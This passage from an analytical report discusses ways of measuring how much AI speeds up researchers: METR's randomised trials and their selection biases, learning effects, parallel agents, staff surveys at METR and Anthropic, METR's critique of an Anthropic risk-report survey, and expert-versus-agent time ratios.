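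Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes that AI saved time. The returning developers' result has changed a lot since early 2025, and their new interval barely overlaps with the old one. This suggests that AI had become more useful to them, though the ten who came back may differ from the six who did not. A simple regression on METR's released data gives a time saving of about 6% across all 57 developers.

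The small gain among the new developers is surprising given METR's explanation for the original slowdown. If large, mature projects limit what AI can do, developers on smaller, newer projects should benefit more. They appear to have benefited less, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

METR does not consider these figures reliable. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more. By late 2025, many developers valued AI so much that they avoided the half of the experiment that required working without it.

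### Refusals and withheld tasks

Some developers, probably those who expected the most from AI, avoided the trial, which made it harder for METR to recruit and keep participants. One developer from the original trial told METR that he would like to help but also really liked using AI. The lower pay probably contributed, since $50 an hour is poor compensation for someone who believes AI saves hours of work.

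Others took part but withheld some tasks. When METR surveyed the participants, between 30% and 50% said they had done this because they didn't want to do the tasks without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. At least one developer in the first trial had also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

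One such task can matter a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it.

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 38 hours | 19.1 hours | 1.99 |
| Without the withheld task | 18 hours | 17.1 hours | 1.05 |

If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, a twofold speedup looks like almost no speedup. Adding participants would not solve the problem, because they would withhold the same kind of task. However, the true multiplier is close to 2 only if the developer would have spent 20 hours on the tenth task without AI. Otherwise, the tenth task is a Cadillac task, and a multiplier of 2 exaggerates its value.

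Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks in the group without AI were easier than average. Completion times without AI would then be too short, making AI seem less helpful than it was.

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It thinks the bias is limited because most developers and tasks seem to have been unaffected, but the missing developers are likely to include the heaviest users of AI. The data offer some support for the view that the figures are too low. AI cut the time by roughly 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. The developer who benefited most saved about 25%. If half of all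 developers and tasks were missing, and they resembled the upper end of those in the trial, the overall saving would rise from 6% to about 20%, a multiplier of 1.25. This is only a rough estimate, because the observed tasks cannot show how much AI would have helped on a 20-hour task that nobody submitted.

Other problems could have distorted the results in either direction. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how much time each task had taken. The reported time with AI is too long if they counted the whole wait, and too short if they overlooked time spent checking on the agent. Some said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation or testing they had added, and a comparison of working times does not capture this.

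### Other designs

METR has proposed several ways to reduce these biases, including running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Developers who would not give up AI for months might do so for a short time, and could be more willing to submit all their tasks.

A trial could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI either for everything or for nothing. Participants would no longer have to wonder before each task whether they could use AI. But some would have to give it up completely, which would probably make even more people refuse to take part. The trial would also need more participants to detect the same effect, because differences in skill between the two groups would add noise.

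METR is also considering methods that do not ask anyone to work without AI. It can study records of how developers use AI, ask them carefully designed questions about their time, or test how well AI agents do tasks on their own. According to METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Amy Deng has already used 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. These methods avoid the refusals but lose the random comparison, so researchers have to estimate in some other way how long the work would have taken without AI.

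Researchers can also give everyone the same fixed task, which prevents participants from withholding the tasks on which AI helps most. The proposal *we need to get serious about uplift studies* describes a cheap version, in which researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks takes a person without AI, then measure how long the tasks take someone with the latest AI. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research.

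Estimating how long tasks would take without AI would be much cheaper than paying people to do them by hand, but the result would be only as accurate as the estimates. One suggested task is to write a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), and the proposal's estimate for this is 80 hours without AI. If someone with AI finished in four hours, the multiplier would be 20, but if the task really takes only 40 hours without AI, the correct multiplier would be 10.

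### The fixed-task pilot

In its November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 on the same task, speeding up a script. The Fable 5 group made as much progress in 4.4 hours as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a relative speedup of 1.8. Since everyone had a capable AI model, METR did not have to find people willing to work without one. It also measured both groups' progress, so it did not have to rely on anyone's estimate of how long the task would have taken.

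METR counted only active human work, so the figure measures how much less of a researcher's time the task needed with the newer model. The saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller. For example, a better model does not necessarily shorten the time a participant may have to wait for the script to run after every change.

The figure of 1.8 also compares one AI model with another, so it is not a speedup multiplier in the usual sense. To convert it, an analyst would have to know how much Opus 4.6 speeds up the same task compared with working without AI:

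speedup from Fable 5 = 1.8 × speedup from Opus 4.6

Fable 5 would make people 2.7 times as fast as working without AI if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, and 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had no effect. This assumes that the relative speedup is the same at every level of performance, which may not be true. The pilot had no group without AI, so its results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

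A large saving in time can also correspond to a small difference in the finished work, because improvements to a script usually become harder to find once the obvious ones are gone. Suppose that participants with Opus 4.6 cut the running time from 100 minutes to 40 after eight hours of work. Participants with Fable 5 reach 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, but only 38 after the full eight. The relative speedup is 1.8, but the final scripts' running times differ by just 5%. The newer model's value then depends on whether the researcher can stop once the script runs in 40 minutes and spend the remaining 3.6 hours on something equally useful.

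The choice of task also matters. A script's running time is easy to measure, so an AI agent can try a change, see whether it helped and try again. Much of AI research gives slower and less certain feedback, particularly when choosing which question to investigate. Earlier trials of programmers gave results from 0.84 to 2.27, depending largely on the work involved, and we can't tell from a single task where in such a range the rest of AI research would fall.

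Comparing successive models, however, has an advantage for studying self-acceleration. The feedback loop depends on each new generation of AI speeding up research more than the last, and METR's design measures that difference directly. By repeating the experiment with the same task, METR could track how much each new model adds even after nobody is willing to work without AI. It would eventually need harder tasks, because once a model finds nearly all the possible improvements within minutes, the next model can add little.

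## Learning curves and changed ways of working

A speedup multiplier depends on both how good the AI is and how well people use it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with the model did better on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most. Participants gained more when they were better at getting useful answers from the model and checking them, and those who did this badly gained little or even lost. A company's multiplier can therefore rise because its staff have learned to use AI better, even if the AI itself hasn't improved.

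Researchers can work faster because AI has improved or because they have learned to use a particular tool better. Only better AI can sustain self-acceleration, because the gains from learning to use a tool eventually level off.

### The early cost of a new tool

A new tool usually takes up time before it saves any. People have to find out which tasks it does well, how much background to give it and how closely to check its work. They may also write standing instructions for an AI agent, add automated tests it can run, or reorganise code so the agent can find the relevant parts.

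Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. At first, AI makes her 1.3 times as fast, but she spends 12 hours a week learning and setting things up. In the other 28 hours she does work that would have taken 28 × 1.3 = 36.4 hours without AI, so her multiplier for the week is 0.91. Six months later, better habits have made her 1.5 times as fast, and setup takes only two hours. She now does 38 × 1.5 = 57 hours' worth of work, a multiplier of 1.43, with the same model. A trial that timed only her tasks would leave out the setup time and give multipliers of 1.3 and 1.5.

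Economists have described the same pattern for whole economies. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, argues that technologies with many uses, such as computers, raise productivity only after firms have retrained workers and redesigned how they work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains that official statistics measure these investments badly, so productivity seems to dip before it accelerates. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting these investments would make 2017 productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure. The lag can last 20 to 30 years for a major technology, though a software team can probably adapt to a new coding tool much faster than a factory could adapt to electricity.

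An early measurement of the speedup from AI may be too low. A later one includes the benefit of months of preparation, so an analyst comparing the two can mistake that benefit for an improvement in the models.

### The dispute over experience in METR's trial

More than half of the developers in METR's early-2025 trial (Becker et al.) had never used Cursor before, which might explain why AI slowed them down. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing the trial on his blog, suspected that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect. He noted that one of the developers who gained most from AI was also among the most experienced with Cursor.

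The trial offers little support for a quick learning effect. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers with and without previous Cursor experience. The result did not change meaningfully when they excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI allowed, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

The original analysis had data from only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI. Including both moved the estimate for the experienced group from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero, but two developers with opposite results are not enough to show how extensive practice affects speed.

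Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with similar or less experience with their tools. Inexperience alone therefore could not explain why METR's result differed. He agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, a possibility the trial could not test.

The entrepreneur Emmett Shear argued that experience with chatbots does not prepare people for tools like Cursor. In *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this partly persuasive, but pointed out that a steep learning curve should have produced some improvement during the trial. A commenter who had advised METR on the statistics added that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. The commenter also expected the slowdown to disappear once developers had enough experience to know when not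 to use AI.

The developers who returned for METR's follow-up trial appeared to gain more from AI than the original group had. Better models, months of practice and the switch to coding agents could all have contributed, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

### Studies that follow the same people

Following the same people for longer should make learning easier to see. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers over 28 months at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It compares each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use did not change to estimate what would have happened anyway.

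Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising afterwards. It was 1.51 times the earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. A more cautious calculation removes changes shared by the whole company in each month. It gives an output of about 1.46 times the earlier level, combining the 12% jump with a further gain of about 30% associated with accumulated use.

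This looks like a learning curve, but it could also reflect better models. Many developers adopted AI soon after June 2025, so their ninth month fell in spring 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release separately but got implausible results, with two of the three releases appearing to reduce output. As a check, they tested an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and its apparent effect was larger than that of two real releases.

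The developers were also using far more AI, with average monthly spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. People who get more done use more AI in the process, so higher output may explain part of the association between AI use and output.

The company also changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Some of the gain may therefore depend on new rules about who checks the code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which also followed professional engineers over time, found that their work shifted modestly towards checking.

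In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that the growing gains from coding agents came mainly from better models rather than from learning. They selected developers who had adopted a tool within three weeks of its release, so that everyone's experience grew at the same time, and checked whether output rose steadily or only when a new model appeared. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits (saved changes to code) fell and then stabilised while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete in 2022 had the same model throughout, and their gain did not grow after an initial spike.

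This is the stronger evidence about late 2025 because months of extra practice had produced no similar rise before the new model arrived. But the data end about a month after the release of Opus 4.5, and new users of any tool tend to experiment a lot at first, which could hide early learning. The autocomplete result is also a weak guide to agents, because accepting or rejecting a suggested line takes much less skill than dividing a project into tasks that an agent can finish.

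### Loss of unaided skill

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it, which would raise the multiplier even if they work no faster with AI than before. Suppose a task takes a programmer 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, a multiplier of 1.25. Two years later, the same kind of task still takes 8 hours with AI, but it would take 12 hours without it because the programmer is out of practice, so the multiplier has risen to 1.5.

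Recruiting developers with a lot of AI experience could raise the measured speedup, because they may have become worse at programming without AI. Becker and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why very experienced Cursor users might appear to gain more, and Rush made the same point to Willison.

There is little direct evidence that professional programmers lose skills by relying on AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 learned less because they could get answers without working through the problems. This is only indirect support, since failing to learn a skill is different from losing one.

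The distortion could also affect studies that compare people with themselves. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) used 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. It estimated that, for the same coding time, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. If regular users had become slower at working without Copilot, some of that difference would come from their weaker performance in the weeks without it.

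Whether this is an error depends on the question. A company that wants to know what would happen if its AI tools failed tomorrow should measure its staff as they are now. To find out how much AI has accelerated research, it needs to compare them with people who have kept in practice at working without AI. It could estimate the loss of skill by giving staff similar tasks without AI every few months, if they agree.

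### Several agents at once

Time per task is a good measure when people do one task at a time, but a developer with several AI agents can start three tasks, move between them and finish all three together. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for participants in its follow-up trial who worked this way.

Suppose three tasks would each take a developer two hours without AI. The developer gives each task to a separate agent, and all three are finished two hours later. In that time, the developer spends half an hour on each task and has half an hour left over.

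| What the analyst counts | Time with AI | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of each task | 2 hours per task | 1 |
| Developer's attention to each task | ½ hour per task | 4 |
| Time to finish all three tasks | 2 hours in total | 3 |

Timing each task from start to finish misses the whole gain. Counting only the developer's attention gives the correct multiplier if the developer spends the spare half hour on something equally useful, but if the developer spends it waiting, the correct multiplier is 3.

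Parallel work can also distort the comparison group in a trial that randomises tasks. A developer might do a task by hand while agents work on other tasks. If checking on the agents adds half an hour to a two-hour task, the task appears to take 2.5 hours without AI. This makes AI look more helpful than it is, particularly if the developer doesn't count that half hour towards the agents' tasks.

An experimenter can avoid dividing up the time by randomly assigning whole days or weeks to work with or without AI, and measuring how much of an agreed task list each person finishes. This requires people to give up AI for longer, and the tasks still need comparable size estimates.

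### Separating learning from better models

Suppose a company measures a multiplier of 1.2 in January, when its researchers use model A, and 1.8 in December, when they use model B. The multiplier has become 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 times as high. To divide this rise between learning and better AI, the company also needs to know how its researchers would have done with the other combinations of skill and model. Suppose the full results are:

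| | January's skills | December's skills |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| Model B | 1.44 | 1.8 |

If the analyst changes the skills first, learning contributes a factor of 1.35 ÷ 1.2 = 1.125 and the better model contributes 1.8 ÷ 1.35 = 1.33. If the analyst changes the model first, the model contributes 1.44 ÷ 1.2 = 1.2 and learning contributes 1.8 ÷ 1.44 = 1.25. On a log scale, learning accounts for 29% of the rise in the first case and 55% in the second. The answers differ because the researchers' new habits help more with model B than with model A. Neither order is more correct, so the analyst could report both or use the average, 42%.

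*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) used two image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, to separate the gains from a better model from the gains from users adapting to it. The researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and measured the improvement to find the effect of the better model. They then compared those results with the results of prompts written for DALL-E 3 to find the effect of adaptation, which accounted for a substantial share of the total improvement. This method is harder to apply to a long session with a coding agent, because each instruction depends on what the agent has just done.

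Researchers can estimate the effect of learning by testing the same people repeatedly with a fixed model, using new tasks of similar difficulty each time. This fills in the top row of the table. Comparing new users with experienced ones is quicker, but the two groups may differ in other ways. In the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were far more productive than their coworkers even before using AI. Randomly choosing who gets training or early access would avoid that problem.

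To estimate the effect of better models, researchers can randomly assign people to an older or a newer one, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compared workers who used different models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%, which makes people about 1.09 times as fast. Because everyone in this design works with AI, it avoids the problem of people losing their skill at working without it. But people need time to adapt to a new model, so the first comparison may understate its eventual benefit. Testing both groups again after several months of practice would show how much more they gain.

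## Researchers' own estimates of their speedup

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI speeds them up. Asking is quick, doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and can cover unreleased models. But researchers have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

### How the wording changes the answer

A question about "productivity" can refer to several different quantities. Take the engineer who used to divide each day equally between documents and pull requests, and whose pull requests AI has made five times as fast. Under METR's value formula, an engineer with perfect self-knowledge would give these answers:

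| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster could you now do the work you did before you had AI? | 1.67 times |
| How long would you have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's? | 2.24 months |
| How long would last month's tasks have taken without AI? | 3 months |
| How many copies of you, all without AI, would your team need to replace you? | About 4 |
| What fraction of last month's value could you have produced without AI? | 45% |

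The answer about copies and the answer in months describe the same gain. The first is larger because it assumes that doubling the number of people yields only 1.5 times as much value, since they have to coordinate.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, adds another possible meaning, the fraction of the work that AI does. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, its researchers are not necessarily ten times as fast, since they may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to instruct the AI. Redwood Research prefers to ask about researcher uplift, which is how much faster staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for the loss of AI.

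### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It measured speed with one question, asking how long their tasks would have taken them without AI. It also asked three questions about value, which it defined as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. These covered months of equally valuable work, copies of the respondent, and the fraction of value.

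The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimate because people spend time on Cadillac tasks, and was surprised that the gap was not larger.

METR intended the answers to the value questions to be consistent with each other, but they were not. The answer in months should have been roughly one divided by the fraction of value, but it differed noticeably from that. The number of copies should have been higher than the number of months, but it was not clearly higher. Many respondents may have given a general impression of how much AI helps instead of working out the specific quantity in each question.

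METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed at the time, so it may contain the same error.

METR found respondents through GitHub, university directories, X and its staff's professional contacts, so they were not a random sample. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have thought about AI more than most or held unusual views about it. About 70% of participants received payment, $200 on average. Half regularly used Claude Code. Participants averaged 12 years of programming experience but only seven months with coding agents. People who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at startups reported larger gains.

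To remove careless answers, METR gave respondents points for contradictions, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, or giving answers in months and copies that differed by a factor of three. METR excluded the 10 respondents with the most points, out of 359. About a third had none. Most of the main results do not depend on the cutoff, but the median for speed does. Passing these checks does not show that someone's answers are true, because a person who consistently overestimates AI would also pass.

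METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer opportunities to benefit from AI.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could examine, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity, not value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven, but this shows little about people who reported a gain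 of 1.5 or 2.

### Willingness to give up pay

Another approach is to ask people what they would give up to keep AI. If AI doubles the value of someone's work, they should be willing to give up a lot for it. The median participant told METR they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for one month.

This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location instead of asking for them. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. More fundamentally, most of the benefit from a productive employee goes to the employer, so an employee's offer could be far below what the AI is worth. The offer also depends on how much the person needs the money and whether they enjoy working with AI.

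Respondents only had to imagine giving up salary to keep AI, so METR suggests making the choice real by taking away some respondents' access for a month. It also suggests asking employers what they would pay, and asking workers about other tools that make them more productive. If people would give up just as much of their salary to keep their calendar software, the 29% figure would be weak evidence about AI in particular.

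### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff repeatedly since 2025, but with different questions and respondents. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) reports that staff said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. A year earlier, the figures were 28% and 20%.

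Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity gain rose from 20% to 50%, which The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes as a two- to threefold increase. That is true of the gain, but the productivity multiplier rose only from 1.2 to 1.5. Staff also said that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. If they counted the time that work would have taken by hand, the 50% overstates the gain in value. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys do count that time.

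The next survey appeared in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own AI research tasks, took notes, and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The median estimate was a gain of 100% and the mean was 220%, or multipliers of 2 and 3.2.

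Anthropic used these answers to help decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher. It would rule this out if fewer than half of the participants thought it could and the median multiplier was below 3. The median was below 3, but the mean was not, because a few people gave very high estimates. Most participants would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, the program through which they used it. Anthropic concluded that the program contributed more to the gain than the model did.

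In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including people who were not heavy users. Their estimates ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain (1.3x to 8x). The median was again 2x, and the mean was 2.5x. The new model may still have increased the speedup, because heavy users tend to report larger gains and this group included more typical staff. With so few people in each group, the matching medians could also be a coincidence.

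In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published the fourfold figure with almost no information about what it had asked or how long people had spent answering. It roughly guessed that staff worked as if they were about 1.55 times as fast at everything, and it believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the multiplier were 4, Redwood Research's estimate of the time until AI could automate coding would fall from about four years to 1.3. Anthropic later published more details of the survey.

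The highest figure, from November 2026, is a roughly 12-fold uplift from models used inside Anthropic. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra cites it from "informal self-reports" by Anthropic staff in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She notes that it is close to her own very uncertain estimate of 10, based on the pace of Anthropic's progress. Her estimate refers to researchers doing everything ten times as fast. The staff figure could measure the same thing, but it could also mean that their current tasks would take 12 times as long without AI.

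| Date | Who answered | Reported multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| November 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 18 staff, mostly very heavy users | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 16 staff, not only heavy users | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 130 employees | Median 4 |
| November 2026 (internal models) | Informal reports from staff | About 12 |

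The answers rose a lot in 15 months, and better AI very likely contributed. But the people changed along with the models, and the questions probably did too, so the table's figures of 1.5 and 12 should not be read as growth in a single quantity. Lorica reports that METR also used employee surveys and interviews with about 15 staff in its assessment of Anthropic. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

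### METR's criticism of the February 2026 survey

Anthropic also asked the 16 people who estimated their speedup from Opus 4.6 whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on these answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low.

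METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence for this conclusion. One significant problem was that the lowest probability staff could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the probability was 45% would choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, the risk could have been far from low.

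The other significant problem was that staff might not be able to judge this at all. METR doubted they could because of the errors developers made in its 2025 trial. It was especially sceptical that people who had used a model only briefly could predict the most it might achieve with better tools.

METR also raised several lesser issues. Staff read in the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model required stricter safety measures. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have encouraged staff to describe the model as less capable. METR also considered 16 people a small sample.

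The way Anthropic handled unexpected answers could have had a similar effect. At first, 11 people said that a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case. Anthropic did not ask the other 11 whether they had underestimated the model, so the answers could move in only one direction.

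Anthropic then wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct the report.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Staff also disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview. A summary of its system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that one of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

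These biases work in the opposite direction from those in the speedup estimates. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them today and still understate what it could soon do alone, so we can't assume that every number from a staff survey is too high.

### Whether a constant overestimate would matter

Surveys could still show whether the speedup is growing, even if everyone overestimates it. If people always report 1.5 times the true multiplier, a rise from 2 to 4 in their answers means the true multiplier has also doubled, from 1.33 to 2.67.

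The developers in METR's 2025 trial did overestimate their speed by a factor of about 1.5, but the same error is also a gap of about 40 percentage points in working time (20% less against 19% more). Both descriptions fit the trial, but they lead to very different corrections when the reported speedup is large:

| Reported multiplier | If people overestimate by a factor of 1.5 | If people underestimate their time by 40 points |
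|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.07 |

For example, a reported multiplier of 4 means that work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. Adding 40 percentage points gives 65%, which is a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54. If the reported multiplier rises from 4 to 12, the true multiplier triples under the first correction but grows by only about a third under the second. The second correction can't be right for very large speedups, since it never produces a multiplier above 2.5. But the trial tested people at only one level of speedup, so it can't show that the first correction is right either.

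The overestimate may also change over time. If Cadillac tasks become more common, reported speedups will rise faster than the value of what people produce. Publicity about METR's trial could shrink the overestimate by making people more cautious. Respondents in METR's survey also estimated their speedup for March 2025 about a year later, so their answers may partly reflect how much better AI felt by the time they answered.

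To find out whether the error is stable, researchers would have to collect people's estimates in several trials and compare them with the measured results. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both from the same people on the same measure. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but that difference does not measure the error. Most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so better AI could explain part of the difference.

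If the same people's answers to the same question rose suddenly by a large amount, that would still be a reason to investigate. It is much harder to tell from a survey whether the multiplier has passed a particular value. If researchers report a multiplier of 4, the true one could be well above or well below 2.

### Better surveys

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, define the question carefully and survey enough people. It also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the gains among employees at their company. They are closer to decisions about AI spending, and METR thinks they might give more realistic and less biased answers. But they do not see how long each task takes, so their answers would also need checking.

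Leaders' estimates can be much lower than those of their staff. In February 2026, the median estimate among 16 Anthropic staff was a twofold gain. That month, chief executive Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He may have meant overall speedup rather than researcher uplift, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

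Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree somewhat about whom to ask. Anthropic points out that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well. Redwood Research cares less about an unbiased sample and would rather ask employees who understand exactly what each kind of speedup means and have thought about AI forecasting. These employees would be less likely to misunderstand the question, but they may share assumptions about how fast AI is improving. A company could survey both this group and a broad sample of employees, and publish the results separately.

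METR suggests that questions about whether AI could replace a researcher let people give any probability, or at least include an option such as "less than 1%". It also wants neutral wording and a description of how long participants had used the model. Redwood Research would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys, which would also make it easier to compare companies.

METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants in later years. In March 2027, it could compare their new answers with the 2.5 they predicted. If they reported 4, either AI had helped them more than they expected, or their impression of its help had grown faster than its real effect. METR would need a measurement that doesn't depend on their opinion to tell which.

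## AI completion times against human experts' times

Timing an expert and an AI agent on the same task gives a comparison that doesn't depend on how fast researchers feel. In its simplest form, the estimate is

completion-time ratio = time an expert needs ÷ time an AI agent takes

If an expert needs ten hours to write and test a data-processing program and an agent does it in half an hour, the ratio of their times is 20. A researcher who uses this agent will not become 20 times as fast, because the agent sometimes fails, someone has to tell it what to do and check the result, and researchers spend much of their time on other work.

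### From a 20-fold ratio to a modest uplift

Suppose the agent succeeds at three-quarters of such tasks, and the researcher does the rest by hand. An average task then takes the agent's half hour plus a quarter of ten hours, or three hours altogether. The researcher also spends half an hour specifying each task and an hour checking the result, which brings the average to 4.5 hours. In general,

time with AI = specifying + agent's working time + checking + (1 − p) × expert's time

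where p is the probability that the agent succeeds. Dividing the expert's time by this total gives the multiplier for these tasks, g. If the tasks took up a share s of the researcher's time before AI, then

uplift on old tasks = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ g]

With a share of 40%, the 20-fold ratio shrinks to an uplift of 1.28:

| Correction | Calculation | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ÷ 0.5 | 20 |
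| Failed attempts | 10 ÷ 3 | 3.3 |
| Specifying and checking | 10 ÷ 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Other work, 60% of the researcher's time | 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2.2) | 1.28 |

Uplift in value would be a little higher, at about 1.4, under a Cobb-Douglas production function.

The agent's speed hardly affects uplift on old tasks. If the agent worked instantly, the completion-time ratio would be infinite, but uplift would rise only to 1.32. Increasing its success rate to 95% would help more, raising uplift to 1.43. Even a perfect agent that needed no instructions or checking could not raise uplift above 1.67, because 60% of the work would take as long as before.

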